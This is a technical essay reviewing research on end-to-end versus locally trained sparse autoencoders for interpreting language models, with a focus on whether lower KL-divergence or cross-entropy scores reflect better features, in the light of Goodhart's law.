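Braun and colleagues conclude that the local SAE must be learning features that are not maximally important for explaining performance. This follows almost automatically from their definition, because they measure importance by the increase in cross-entropy, and two of the three SAEs were trained on a closely related quantity. The result does show that the two goals differ, since an SAE can use many of its active latents for things that make little difference to the prediction.

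They also have one piece of evidence for this that doesn't depend on the score. At layer 10, the activations vary most along one direction, where they have enormous values at the first token of a text and smaller outliers at the tokens that separate documents. The local SAE had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from that direction. The SAE trained with the downstream term had 2 latents in the same region, and it reproduced the activation's component along the direction almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but badly everywhere else (0.262).

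To test whether the network uses that component, the team ran the original model without either SAE and replaced the component, at every position except the first, with the one from an unrelated text. This changed the prediction by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than the same swap along any other of the 30 highest-variance directions. So the local SAE was reconstructing something the network hardly uses, and the other SAE could drop it with little effect on the prediction. This is only one direction, though, and 593 latents are under 2% of the local SAE's live dictionary.

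### The answer to Goodhart's law

Braun and colleagues raise Goodhart's law themselves and answer it in two sentences. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Researchers should prefer explanations of a network that account for more of its performance.
2. The cross-entropy increase, KL divergence and downstream reconstruction error all measure how much performance an SAE accounts for.
3. So researchers should optimise those measures directly.

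It is hard to object to preferring SAEs that explain more of the model's performance. If the model predicts much worse with the SAE in place, the SAE has lost information the model needed, however sensible its latents look. But this preference holds only when other things are equal, a condition Braun and colleagues attach to each of their main metrics. Without it, the best explanation would be the original activation, which accounts for all of the performance but explains nothing. Training on the score tends to make other things unequal, because gradient descent will sacrifice any property the loss doesn't protect if that lowers the loss.

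Braun and colleagues call the three measures "quantitative proxies of performance explained", so they accept that the score is a proxy. KL divergence on new text is about as good as a proxy for performance explained can be, so Goodhart's law is of little concern for that purpose. Critics of the score question whether explaining more performance means having found the features that the network uses. The defence answers them only if the two are the same thing.

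The conclusion is still strong as an argument about what to train on, because every SAE trains on some proxy. Someone who avoids KL divergence because of Goodhart's law, and trains on reconstruction error instead, has picked another proxy, and the layer 10 example shows one way that proxy goes wrong. But it doesn't follow that KL divergence or the cross-entropy increase can then serve as the evidence that training worked. Even someone who accepts the whole defence and trains end to end needs a different measurement to find out whether the latents are any good.

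Explaining more of a model's performance does not, in general, guarantee that the explanation has the right mechanism, because different procedures can produce the same outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses the familiar example of sorting algorithms and builds a small case with transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input through a sparse set of latents.

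The network in Olah's case takes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. When trained on random lists, the transcoder learns this same solution. Olah then repeats one list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, so that it makes up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learns a latent that recognises this list and outputs its answer, a step the original network doesn't have. This latent forms because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three. The resulting transcoder is sparse and accurate, but it wrongly explains how the network handles that list.

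Olah presents the note as preliminary, and a transcoder is not an end-to-end SAE. But the note also suggests that such errors are limited because a transcoder has to match the true activations after a single step, which leaves it little room to depart from the model's own computation. Similarly, two sorting algorithms would probably have to be the same if their memory had to match after every operation. The problem can get worse when a transcoder has more freedom. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that transcoders whose latents can write to many later layers at once can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps.

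An end-to-end SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small has to match the original model only at the output, six layers later. Those six layers keep their original weights, but the SAE can feed them activations they would never normally receive.

### Same prediction, different activations

Inserting the end-to-end SAE and inserting the local SAE increased cross-entropy by almost the same amount, but the end-to-end SAE led to much larger reconstruction error at every later layer. Braun and colleagues take this to mean that the activations follow a different path through the network, and that the model may be reaching its predictions through different computations.

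Some of the difference is only in length. GPT-2 normalises the activation before each block, so a shrunken copy can still produce nearly the same output. Excluding the first token, the end-to-end SAEs' outputs had on average 67% of the original length at layer 2, 31% at layer 6 and 15% at layer 10, against 91% or more for the local SAEs. This shrinkage does some harm, because each later block adds its own full-sized output to the shrunken stream, which distorts the proportions. When the team normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs explained much more of the variance than before, but still much less than the local SAEs. Their outputs also pointed in the wrong direction more often.

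A second warning sign appeared when Braun and colleagues retrained each kind of SAE with a new random seed, which changes the SAE's starting weights and the text it sees. For every decoder direction in one run's dictionary, they looked for the closest direction in the other's. Local SAEs learned similar directions both times, but end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones, even though their scores hardly changed.

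Different decoder directions might be harmless if the latents still fired on the same tokens. A reader of the paper's online summary raised this possibility and checked it using the team's repeated runs. The end-to-end latents from different seeds overlapped much less in the tokens they fired on, and their encoder and decoder directions differed too.

A network with two coordinates is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the activation on some token is $(1, 0)$ and the output depends only on the first coordinate. One SAE has a latent with direction $(1,0)$, and another has a latent with direction $(1,5)$. If each latent fires with activity 1, the reconstructions are

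$$\hat{x}_A = (1,0), \qquad \hat{x}_B = (1,5)$$

Both have a first coordinate of 1, so the output is identical and the KL divergence is zero for both. The squared reconstruction error is 0 for the first SAE and 25 for the second, so local training would penalise $(1,5)$. The KL divergence is also zero for $(1,-5)$, which points almost directly away from $(1,5)$. Two training runs could therefore end in nearly opposite directions with the same score. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) likewise attributes the poor reconstructions from training on KL divergence alone to the existence of several plausible paths through the model.

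The sparsity penalty removes some of this freedom. SAE directions have length one, so the latent for $(1,5)$ has to fire at $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1, to produce the same first coordinate, which raises the penalty. Smaller departures raise it much less, and the direction $(1, 0.3)$ incurs a penalty only about 4% higher than $(1,0)$. TopK SAEs, such as the end-to-end ones in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), don't penalize high activity, so they lack even this constraint. The penalty also didn't prevent the large variation between seeds, since those SAEs were trained with it.

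A defender could reply that the SAE's value for the second coordinate doesn't matter because nothing uses it. That is a good reply when the SAE omits something the network ignores, as in the layer 10 example, but a weaker one when the SAE adds a 5 that wasn't in the original activation. Anyone who studies the direction $(1,5)$ to learn what the network represents will mostly be studying an accident of training. A later layer might also use the second coordinate on some other kind of text, and then the extra 5 would change the output.

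The seed result is the most direct evidence in the paper for the worry about Goodhart's law. If the network has one set of features, two very different dictionaries can't both be a good match for it, and the score rates them as equals. There is another possible reading, in which the network has far more features than an SAE has latents and each seed picks up a different selection. But the local SAEs started with the same number of latents and agreed with each other. (Local SAEs are less consistent on larger models, so their stability here may owe something to the size of GPT-2 small.)

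### Adding the later layers to the loss

The downstream term fixes the two-coordinate example. Because the blocks only add to the residual stream, an error at the SAE's layer travels forward unless a later block cancels it. Let $\delta$ be the SAE's error at layer $l$, and $g_j$ what the block at layer $j$ adds. Then

$$\hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} = \delta + \sum_{j=l}^{k-1} \Big[ g_j\big(\hat{x}^{(j)}\big) - g_j\big(x^{(j)}\big) \Big]$$

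If the blocks read only the first coordinate, they add the same thing with and without the SAE, so the sum is zero. The error at every later layer is still $(0,5)$, and the downstream term is 25 for the direction $(1,5)$ and 0 for $(1,0)$.

Adding the downstream term also worked on GPT-2 small. The SAEs trained with it had almost the same reconstruction errors at later layers as the local SAEs, learned similar directions across seeds, and lost little of the improvement in the score. Their directions were also closer to those of the local SAEs, though they fell into two groups, one with near counterparts in the local dictionary and one quite unlike anything in it.

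The same equation shows a drawback of the downstream term. Suppose the original activation is $(1,3)$ and the network never uses the 3. An SAE trained on KL divergence can leave it out without increasing that loss. With the downstream term, leaving it out adds a squared error of 9 at every later layer, so training favours reconstructing it. Braun and colleagues criticised reconstruction error for the same fault, and they acknowledge that the extra term may encourage less important features. The strength of this effect depends on $\beta_l$. The SAE that dropped the useless direction at layer 10 had a weight of 0.05, a fiftieth of the weight at layers 2 and 6.

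Training on downstream reconstruction error also makes it weaker evidence. Researchers could use this error to find the problem with the end-to-end SAEs because those SAEs had not been trained to reduce it. For an SAE that was, a low error at later layers shows only that the optimisation worked. If such an SAE found a new way to keep both the predictions and the later activations close while using the wrong latents, neither metric would detect it.

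No loss included consistency between seeds, so the improvement there is evidence that the dictionary is not just an accident of the random seed. It can't show that the dictionary is correct, since a loss with a single clear minimum leads every seed to the same solution, whether or not that solution is good.

### Checks that stayed outside the loss

The paper's main outside check is an automated interpretability score, a type of metric that Gemma Scope 2 also reports. Braun and colleagues scored about 200 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. They call the score imperfect but unbiased, and training does not seem to have biased it, because none of the SAEs were trained on it.

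The result depends on how one pairs the SAEs. When paired by similar L0, downstream and local SAEs had no detectable difference in score at any of the three layers. At layer 6, the downstream SAE's average score was 0.01 lower than the local one's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.05. When paired by similar cross-entropy increase, the downstream SAE scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10.

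Pairing the SAEs by L0 is the better test. Pairing by cross-entropy matches them on a quantity that one of them was trained on, and that SAE then has about half as many active latents as the other. Its advantage disappeared when L0 was similar, so the advantage probably came from its greater sparsity. A supporter of end-to-end training would fairly reply that greater sparsity at the same performance is the benefit, but that argument again relies on the cross-entropy score.

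The finding of no difference makes a large loss of interpretability unlikely, which is what the team wanted to check. It would be stronger evidence if automated interpretability reliably separated good dictionaries from bad ones, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that random baselines match fully trained SAEs on all the standard evaluation metrics. A latent can also be easy to describe even if the network doesn't use it.

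More seriously, the team ran this check only on the local and downstream SAEs. The paper's abstract reports a gain for end-to-end SAEs with no loss of interpretability, but nobody scored the latents of the SAEs trained on KL divergence alone. Those SAEs have the lowest L0 in the table, large errors at later layers and unstable dictionaries.

Braun and colleagues also inspected groups of latents by hand. At layer 6, the local SAE had separate latents for "led by", "posted by", "killed by" and many similar phrases, while the downstream SAE's latents fired on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. Here the downstream SAE seems to have removed needless splitting. Another group is harder to judge. The local SAE had 67 latents that raise the probability of words that open a new sentence, while the downstream SAE had 3 in the same region and 19 in a neighbouring region that seemed similar.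 Some of the local latents distinguish technical writing, where "Additionally" is likely to come next, from recipes, where "Then" is. That distinction affects the prediction, so at least some of the splitting was functional by the paper's own definition.

A last experiment tested the SAEs on subject-verb agreement, with 1,000 examples for each of four sentence patterns. It measured how strongly the model favoured the right verb over the wrong one with an SAE in place, on a scale where 100% means no change and 0% is the result of ablating the residual stream. This test ought to suit end-to-end training, because it measures only the output. At layer 6, among SAEs with similar cross-entropy increases, the local SAE kept 96% of the preference in sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have", the end-to-end SAE 94.5% and the downstream SAE 79.2%. With a relative clause in between, as in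 "The athletes that the managers like do", the local SAE scored lowest, at 79%, while the end-to-end and downstream SAEs scored 104.7% and 95.5%. No type of SAE did consistently better across tasks and layers.

The team then kept only the latents with the largest effect on each task and replaced the others with their average values. The end-to-end SAE needed fewer latents to restore the model's preference than the other two SAEs, which needed about the same number. Its latents could matter more to the network, or each could combine the information that later layers use to produce the right verb. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Braun and colleagues call the agreement results inconclusive and suggest that single tasks may be too noisy for comparing training methods.

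## Lower cross-entropy loss without better features

When Braun and colleagues compared end-to-end and local SAEs, the score and the latents both changed, so it was hard to tell how much of the better score came from better latents. Two studies from 2025 came closer to separating the two. One reduced the cross-entropy increase by changing the language model but not the SAE. The other made small changes to trained SAEs and scored them on SAEBench.

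### Changing the language model around a frozen SAE

Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark of MIT ran the first experiment in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*. They inserted a trained SAE into a language model, froze the weights of both, and added small trainable corrections called low-rank adapters to the language model's layers. An adapter keeps the original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

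$$\hat{h}(x) = W_0 x + A B x$$

$A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, so the whole correction passes through $r$ numbers. Chen and colleagues trained $A$ and $B$ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. End-to-end training has the same goal, but it adjusts the SAE instead of the language model.

Chen and colleagues' largest set of runs used Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The number of active latents in these SAEs varies from token to token, and an adapter in an earlier layer could have changed the average number, so they adapted only the layers after the SAE. Training on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the gap in cross-entropy on held-out text, leaving an increase of 0.01 to 0.17.

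The SAE could not have improved in these runs. The layers before it did not change, so it received the same activations. Its own weights did not change either, so every latent kept its direction and fired on the same tokens with the same strength. Both scores belong to the same SAE, although anyone who saw only the scores would think the second came from a much better one.

Adapting only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the loss reduction from adapting all the later layers. Although the average loss fell, it rose on 37% of tokens. Adaptation moved the activations after the SAE slightly closer to the original ones, so the adapters don't seem to have pushed the model onto a different computational path, which was the worry with end-to-end SAEs.

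The experiment shows that a large part of the cross-entropy increase depends on how well the later layers handle the SAE's errors. SAEs are compared on the same language model, so any difference in their scores must come from the SAEs. But if the later layers can learn to handle a particular SAE's errors, an SAE trained on KL divergence might learn to make errors that the later layers already handle well. Testing whether this happens in practice requires a different experiment, with the language model fixed.

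The study's other results are harder to interpret because many come from runs that also changed the layers before the SAE. Chen and colleagues could do this with TopK SAEs, whose L0 stays the same whatever activations they receive. On Gemma-2-2B, a TopK SAE with adapters on every layer reached a loss of 2.57 after 12 hours of training, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss than the SAE with adapters. The team did not tune the learning rate for the end-to-end SAEs, which may not have finished training.

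The team also ran SAEBench on the Gemma-2-2B SAE, again with adapters on every layer. Two of the metrics measure how removing latents affects classifiers. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether this can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether it can damage the classifier for one concept without damaging the others. The best SCR score rose from 0.448 to 0.526 and the best TPP score from 0.372 to 0.412. Accuracy at recognising a concept from a single latent rose from 0.732 to 0.760. Automated interpretability and absorption barely changed. Absorption occurs when a latent fails to fire on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent fires instead.

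The TPP gain is fairly convincing because the score rose at every number of removed latents tested. The SCR gain comes mostly from one setting. With 100 latents removed, the score rose from 0.400 to 0.526, but with 50 removed there was no difference. All of these figures come from a single SAE.

More importantly, the gains can't be evidence of a better dictionary, because the dictionary was frozen. The earlier layers had changed, so the SAE received different activations and its latents could fire on different tokens. Those activations may have become easier for the SAE to represent. If only the later layers had changed, single latents could not have become more or less accurate at recognising concepts, because that test uses only the latents' activity.

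Chen and colleagues also tested steering, in which an experimenter strengthens one latent's direction in the activation to push the model towards a topic. They chose latents for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19, and measured how much steering raised the probability of text on the topic. On a scale where the original log-likelihoods run from 0 to 100, steering worked 0.44 to 2.50 points better in the adapted model, with little or no extra effect on unrelated text. They don't specify which layers they adapted for this test. Both models used the same four directions, so the difference comes from how the models responded to them.

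### Small corrections to a trained SAE

In the second study, *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Adam Karvonen, who also led the work on SAEBench, kept the language model fixed and fine-tuned the SAE. The SAE first trains locally as usual. For the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run, the loss becomes an equal mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence:

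$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is recalculated for every batch because the two losses can differ in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000. This short fine-tune closed 20% to 50% of the cross-entropy gap.

Karvonen then looked for the smallest change that would produce the gain, using a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Rank-2 adapters on the SAE's own weights captured more than half of it. The SAE's encoder has about 151 million weights, and a rank-2 adapter for it has about 136,000, or roughly 0.09% as many. The adapter adjusts all 65,000 latents using only two numbers computed from each activation, which leaves little room to learn thousands of new features.

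Another variant left the SAE alone and put a small map after it. With $U$ and $V$ as thin matrices, the corrected output is

$$y = \hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$$

Substituting the SAE's decoder for $\hat{x}$ gives

$$y = (I+UV)\,b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\big(d_i + UV d_i\big)$$

So the map is equivalent to replacing each decoder direction $d_i$ with $d_i + UVd_i$. The activations $f_i(x)$ don't change, so each latent still fires on the same tokens. All the shifts lie in the low-dimensional space spanned by the columns of $U$. This correction gave about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the whole SAE, as did a small neural network in the same place.

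Adding either correction to an SAE that had already been fine-tuned brought almost no further gain. Karvonen concludes that local training leaves an easily correctable source of error, which the different methods all remove. The overlap doesn't prove that full fine-tuning works the same way as the small map, and the map leaves about 40% of the gain unexplained, some of which could come from better features. But an SAE can get much of the improvement without any of its latents firing differently.

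A simple example with invented figures shows how. Suppose that one latent fires equally often on two kinds of token, always with an activity of 1. Along one coordinate, the right amount to add is 1 for the first kind and 2 for the second, but the latent has to add the same amount $c$ to both. Reconstruction error is lowest at $c = 1.5$. Now suppose the model's predictions have a sensitivity of 0.1 to this coordinate on the first kind of token and 1 on the second. Using the earlier approximation for small errors, the average KL divergence is

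$$\tfrac{1}{4}\Big[0.1\,(c-1)^2 + (c-2)^2\Big]$$

which is lowest at about $c = 1.91$. Moving $c$ from 1.5 to 1.91 cuts the KL divergence by two thirds, from 0.069 to 0.023, while the reconstruction error rises from 0.25 to 0.42. The latent still fires on both kinds of token and still can't tell them apart. A better dictionary would have a latent for each.

Real SAEs show a similar trade-off. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL divergence alone, the loss on validation text was nearly the same as with a mixture of KL divergence and reconstruction error, but the reconstruction error was much higher.

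*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result with similar implications. Its method finds the layer whose activation matters most to the prediction for each token, then trains one SAE on the selected activations. Inserting this SAE into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lowered the model's cross-entropy by 0.20, although inserting an SAE usually raises it. The researchers then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on reconstruction error plus KL divergence. The reported KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, but the cross-entropy rose from 0.20 below the original model's to 0.07 above it.

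The likely reason is that this SAE had been correcting some of the model's mistakes, which KL divergence penalises. The encoder was frozen, so each latent responded to a given activation exactly as before, even though one score improved a lot and the other got worse. Neither change is evidence of whether the SAE had found the right latents.

### What happened to the independent metrics

Optimizing for lower loss would be harmless if the features tended to improve as the loss fell. Karvonen checked whether they do by fine-tuning SAEs from the SAEBench collection for 15 million tokens and running the benchmark before and after. A separate comparison on the same benchmark covered SAEs trained end to end from the start. The table shows the direction of the results on three metrics. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact the model outputs about something, such as a city's location,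 without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

| SAE | Cross-entropy increase | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, after fine-tuning | Lower | Better | Worse | Worse |
| TopK, after fine-tuning | Lower | Worse | Better | Better |
| TopK, end-to-end from the start | Similar to fine-tuned SAEs | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Fine-tuning improved the cross-entropy of both the ReLU and TopK SAEs, but the two moved in opposite directions on all three metrics. Some of the ReLU changes were large, including an improvement in recognising concepts from a few latents. The TopK changes were smaller and less consistent. Nobody could have predicted from the lower loss alone whether RAVEL scores would rise or fall.

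Karvonen suggests two reasons for the difference. ReLU SAEs started with worse reconstructions, so they had more room to improve. They also suffer from shrinkage, which KL divergence may help correct. Both concern how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activation, and better reconstruction could improve some metrics even if the latents kept the same meanings.

SCR and TPP scores also depend on how many latents the evaluator removes, which is 20 in the main results. When Karvonen tried several numbers and kept the best result for each SAE, the gains for TopK SAEs grew, especially for the larger ones, but the ReLU SAEs still got worse.

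### End-to-end and local training at the same loss

The last row of the table is the most direct test of whether equal scores mean equally good features. Karvonen trained TopK SAEs of the same size in three ways. The first group trained on reconstruction error for 475 million tokens. The second started from those SAEs and trained for another 25 million tokens on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence. The third used the mixture for all 500 million tokens. Karvonen calls this third method end-to-end training, although Braun and colleagues' version left out reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer.

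The main series covered four sparsity levels on Gemma-2-2B. At L0s of 40, 80 and 160, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or slightly beat the end-to-end SAEs on cross-entropy, in about half the training time. At an L0 of 20, they did worse and had not finished converging. At an L0 of 160, even the SAEs trained only on reconstruction error did about as well as the end-to-end ones.

The end-to-end SAEs nevertheless did notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR. Karvonen infers that they might have found fundamentally different features that achieve a similar KL divergence. If cross-entropy reliably tracked these aspects of quality, SAEs with comparable cross-entropy should have scored about the same.

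One reason for caution is that the KL training in this comparison used less varied batches than local training normally does. Local training normally shuffles activations from many texts, so each step uses a varied sample. Training on KL divergence can't do this, because the model has to process tokens in order. With a batch size of 1, each step used up to 1,024 consecutive tokens from a single sequence. Karvonen suspects that these closely related tokens may have harmed the features.

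All three groups saw the same data in the same order, though, so the lack of shuffling can explain the result only if it harms training on KL divergence more than local training. There is weak evidence that it might. Fine-tuning slightly lowered TPP and SCR for these SAEs, but it had raised both for SAEBench's TopK SAEs, which were trained on shuffled activations. But when Karvonen fine-tuned SAEBench's TopK SAEs with batches of 2 and 32 sequences, the benchmark results were nearly the same. That test covered only a short fine-tune, so settling the question would require full end-to-end training at several batch sizes.

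The comparison also used only one SAE design, and Karvonen did not retune the learning rate for end-to-end training. The metrics are also uncertain, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that some SAEBench scores decline as an SAE trains.

Karvonen also suggests an explanation that favours end-to-end training. SAEBench gives higher scores to SAEs whose latents are separated and easy to interpret, but a model's own representations could be more entangled. End-to-end SAEs might score lower because they are more faithful to what the model computes.

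The alternative reading could explain the results on absorption, SCR and TPP, which all depend on concepts that people chose. It is a weaker explanation for RAVEL, where the evaluator changes latents and checks the model's output. Latents that matched the model's own variables should give good control over that output, unless the model stores a city's location and language together. The alternative reading also yields no prediction that would distinguish faithful but entangled latents from wrong ones, and without such a test, a low benchmark score can't count in favour of an SAE.

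### Later comparisons

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, compared ordinary TopK SAEs with KL-trained SAEs on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both kinds on activations from the same text, then measured automated interpretability and coverage, meaning how well the best single latent could identify attributes of a user, such as marital status.

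The ordinary SAEs improved substantially when L0 rose from 16 to 50, while the KL-trained SAEs gained less. The KL-trained SAEs' interpretability levelled off at around 72 million tokens, and their coverage got worse with more data. Huang and colleagues suggest that KL divergence may be too "easy" to optimise compared with reconstruction error, giving the SAE less to learn from. The longest runs used 144 million tokens, far fewer than the billions behind many public SAEs, so the results might differ after longer training.

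The same study contains a clearer case of the loss improving without better features. Its main method trains an encoder to pass a few active concepts to a second language model, which uses them to predict the text that follows. In an early version, the prediction loss fell steadily, but coverage declined between 36 million and 72 million tokens and interpretability stopped improving. Nearly a third of the concepts had stopped firing. An extra loss term that revived inactive concepts improved coverage and interpretability in the longer runs.

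The closest follow-up from 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al.), comes partly from the people who proposed end-to-end SAEs. It replaced all four MLP sublayers of a small four-layer language model with transcoders trained on KL divergence at the output, under one of two conditions. In the first, each transcoder read the original model's activations. In the second, it read activations that already contained the earlier transcoders' errors. A faithful copy of an MLP should work about equally well in both.

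The KL-trained transcoders worked well only in the condition they had trained in. Those trained on original activations raised cross-entropy by as little as 0.18 in that condition, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received one another's errors. Those trained with the errors raised it by as little as 0.32 with them and by 1.6 to 2.2 without them. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained with errors had learned a "compensatory strategy", partly correcting for the errors of earlier transcoders. Measuring cross-entropy only in the training condition would not have revealed this.

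On a test of whether the texts that activate a latent have something in common, locally trained transcoders did about as well as the team's own decomposition method, while end-to-end transcoders did worse. They were also less consistent across random seeds than locally trained ones. For transcoders that each replace one layer, the average similarity between a latent and its closest match in another run was 0.44 with end-to-end training and 0.81 with local training.

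Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give the seed result, because a network may have many equally valid decompositions. They also have their own method to promote, though it scored only about 0.5 on the same measure of consistency. An SAE at a single layer has no earlier SAEs to compensate for, so it can't fail in quite this way. The study found the same combination of good scores and doubtful latents in a related method, but it is not a replication of Karvonen's comparison.

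Training on a network's function can still produce better features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared an SAE with a transcoder in a setting where the true features were known. The transcoder's directions matched the true ones better, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 against 0.465 for the SAE's decoder. The paper attributes this to the stricter demands of reproducing the MLP's behaviour. But that transcoder had to match the output of one MLP, which is a much tighter constraint than matching the network's final prediction.

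### Where a lower loss still helps

A lower loss is useful in itself to people who want to run a language model with the SAE left in place. Gemma-2-2B answered 49.3% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Inserting an SAE cut this to 44.2%, and the adapters that Chen and colleagues trained raised it to 45.8%.

Training on KL divergence could also help circuit analysis, which traces how latents at different layers combine to produce an output. Researchers usually write the activation as $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$ and treat the SAE's error $\epsilon$ as an extra part of the circuit, called an error node. Karvonen notes that this node is often among the most important contributors to the output, although nobody knows what it contains. KL training reduces the errors that affect predictions most, so it should make the error node less important.

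The gain could be larger when researchers insert SAEs at many layers at once, because the errors accumulate. Adapting Llama-3.1-8B reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven SAEs inserted, and from 3.55 to 2.45 with three. But the resulting circuit describes the adapted model, and some of its steps may not exist in the original.

A smaller error node doesn't guarantee a more accurate circuit, even when the language model stays fixed. In the example where a latent fires on two kinds of token, fine-tuning makes the error matter less, but the latent still mixes the two kinds. The circuit would then show that latent as the source of an effect that used to appear, more accurately, as unexplained error. Neither Karvonen nor Chen and colleagues tested whether their changes lead to more accurate circuits.

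## Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Local training never uses the model's predictions, so it can't exploit the later layers as end-to-end training might. But Goodhart's law still applies when researchers score the SAE on explained variance, which is a rescaling of the reconstruction error it was trained to reduce.

In the extreme case of unlimited latents, an SAE can reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have the wrong features. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$, no offsets, and the same directions in its encoder and decoder could have one latent for every possible activation $x$, pointing in the direction $x/\lVert x \rVert$. No other direction has a larger projection onto $x$, so this latent fires with activity $\lVert x \rVert$ and reproduces $x$ exactly. The SAE explains 100% of the variance with an L0 of 1, but all we can learn from a latent firing is that the model is in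 one particular state.

Nobody could build this SAE. If the activations of GPT-2 small were spread evenly over all directions of their 768-dimensional space, an SAE with an L0 of 1 would need more than $10^{270}$ latents to capture 81% of each activation's squared length. Real activations are less spread out, but an SAE that had only memorised its training text would still do badly on new text.

Milder versions of this failure need very few latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions of length one, and each activation is the sum of one colour and one shape. A dictionary of the six true features reconstructs every activation with two active latents, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary of the nine combinations, such as "red triangle", does so with one active latent of activity $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.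 The dictionary of combinations therefore has a lower L0 and a lower training loss, even though the model represents colour and shape separately. With ten colours and ten shapes, the true dictionary needs 20 latents and the dictionary of combinations needs 100, so the number of available latents limits how many combinations an SAE can learn.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported a result that looked like Goodhart's law in local training. Gurnee ran GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens with SAEs from the early public release, replacing the original activation on each token with the SAE's output. Gurnee then repeated the run with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. Both replacements had the same reconstruction error, but the SAE's output raised KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer, and cross-entropy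 2 to 4 times as much.

Several simple explanations failed. Shrinkage makes SAE outputs too short, but shortening the original activation to the same length hardly changed the predictions. A few outlier tokens weren't responsible either, because the whole distribution of KL divergences had shifted upwards. Nor was it enough to blame errors compounding across neighbouring tokens, since the SAE's output still did more than twice the damage when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token. The gap was smaller for SAEs on the output of attention sublayers, where the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

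The earlier approximation for small errors shows why this looks like Goodhart's law. If an error has length $\epsilon$ and a completely random direction, its average KL divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big] \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F)}{n}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(F)/n$ is the model's sensitivity averaged over all $n$ directions. An SAE error of the same length that costs several times as much must lie mostly in directions of above-average sensitivity. Local training counts error equally in every direction, so an SAE could improve its score by removing harmless errors and keeping harmful ones. Gurnee warned that lowering reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful to the model.

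Gurnee also suggested a more innocent explanation: a random direction is a bad baseline. Imagine that activations have 1,000 dimensions but occupy only 500 of them, and that the other 500 don't affect the model's output. Half of a random error's squared length falls in those unused dimensions. An SAE's error lies mostly where the activations do, so it has twice the effect even if nothing is wrong with the SAE. A ratio of 4.5 would require the model to use only about 220 of the 1,000 dimensions.

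Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this explanation with more realistic directions. One of their baselines is the difference between two real activations taken from unrelated text. If activations are sums of features, with strengths $a_i$ and directions $v_i$, then

$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \big(a_i(x_1) - a_i(x_2)\big)\,v_i$$

so the difference is itself a combination of features. Their other baseline uses pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They kept the original activation out of both baselines, because partly erasing it has a large effect of its own, which had distorted an earlier comparison by Heimersheim and a colleague.

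Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap with completely random directions, but most of it went away with the new baselines. At layer 6, SAE errors and the covariance-matched directions had nearly the same effect across a range of L0 values. The match varied between layers, which they say still needs explaining. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) summarise the follow-up work more strongly, saying it found that the effect disappears.

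Another experiment on GPT-2 suggests that SAE outputs are fairly normal inputs for the model. As an activation moves away from its starting point, the model's predictions hardly change at first, then change quickly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found similar initial plateaus around SAE reconstructions of real activations, with a small, systematic shift in where the rapid change occurred.

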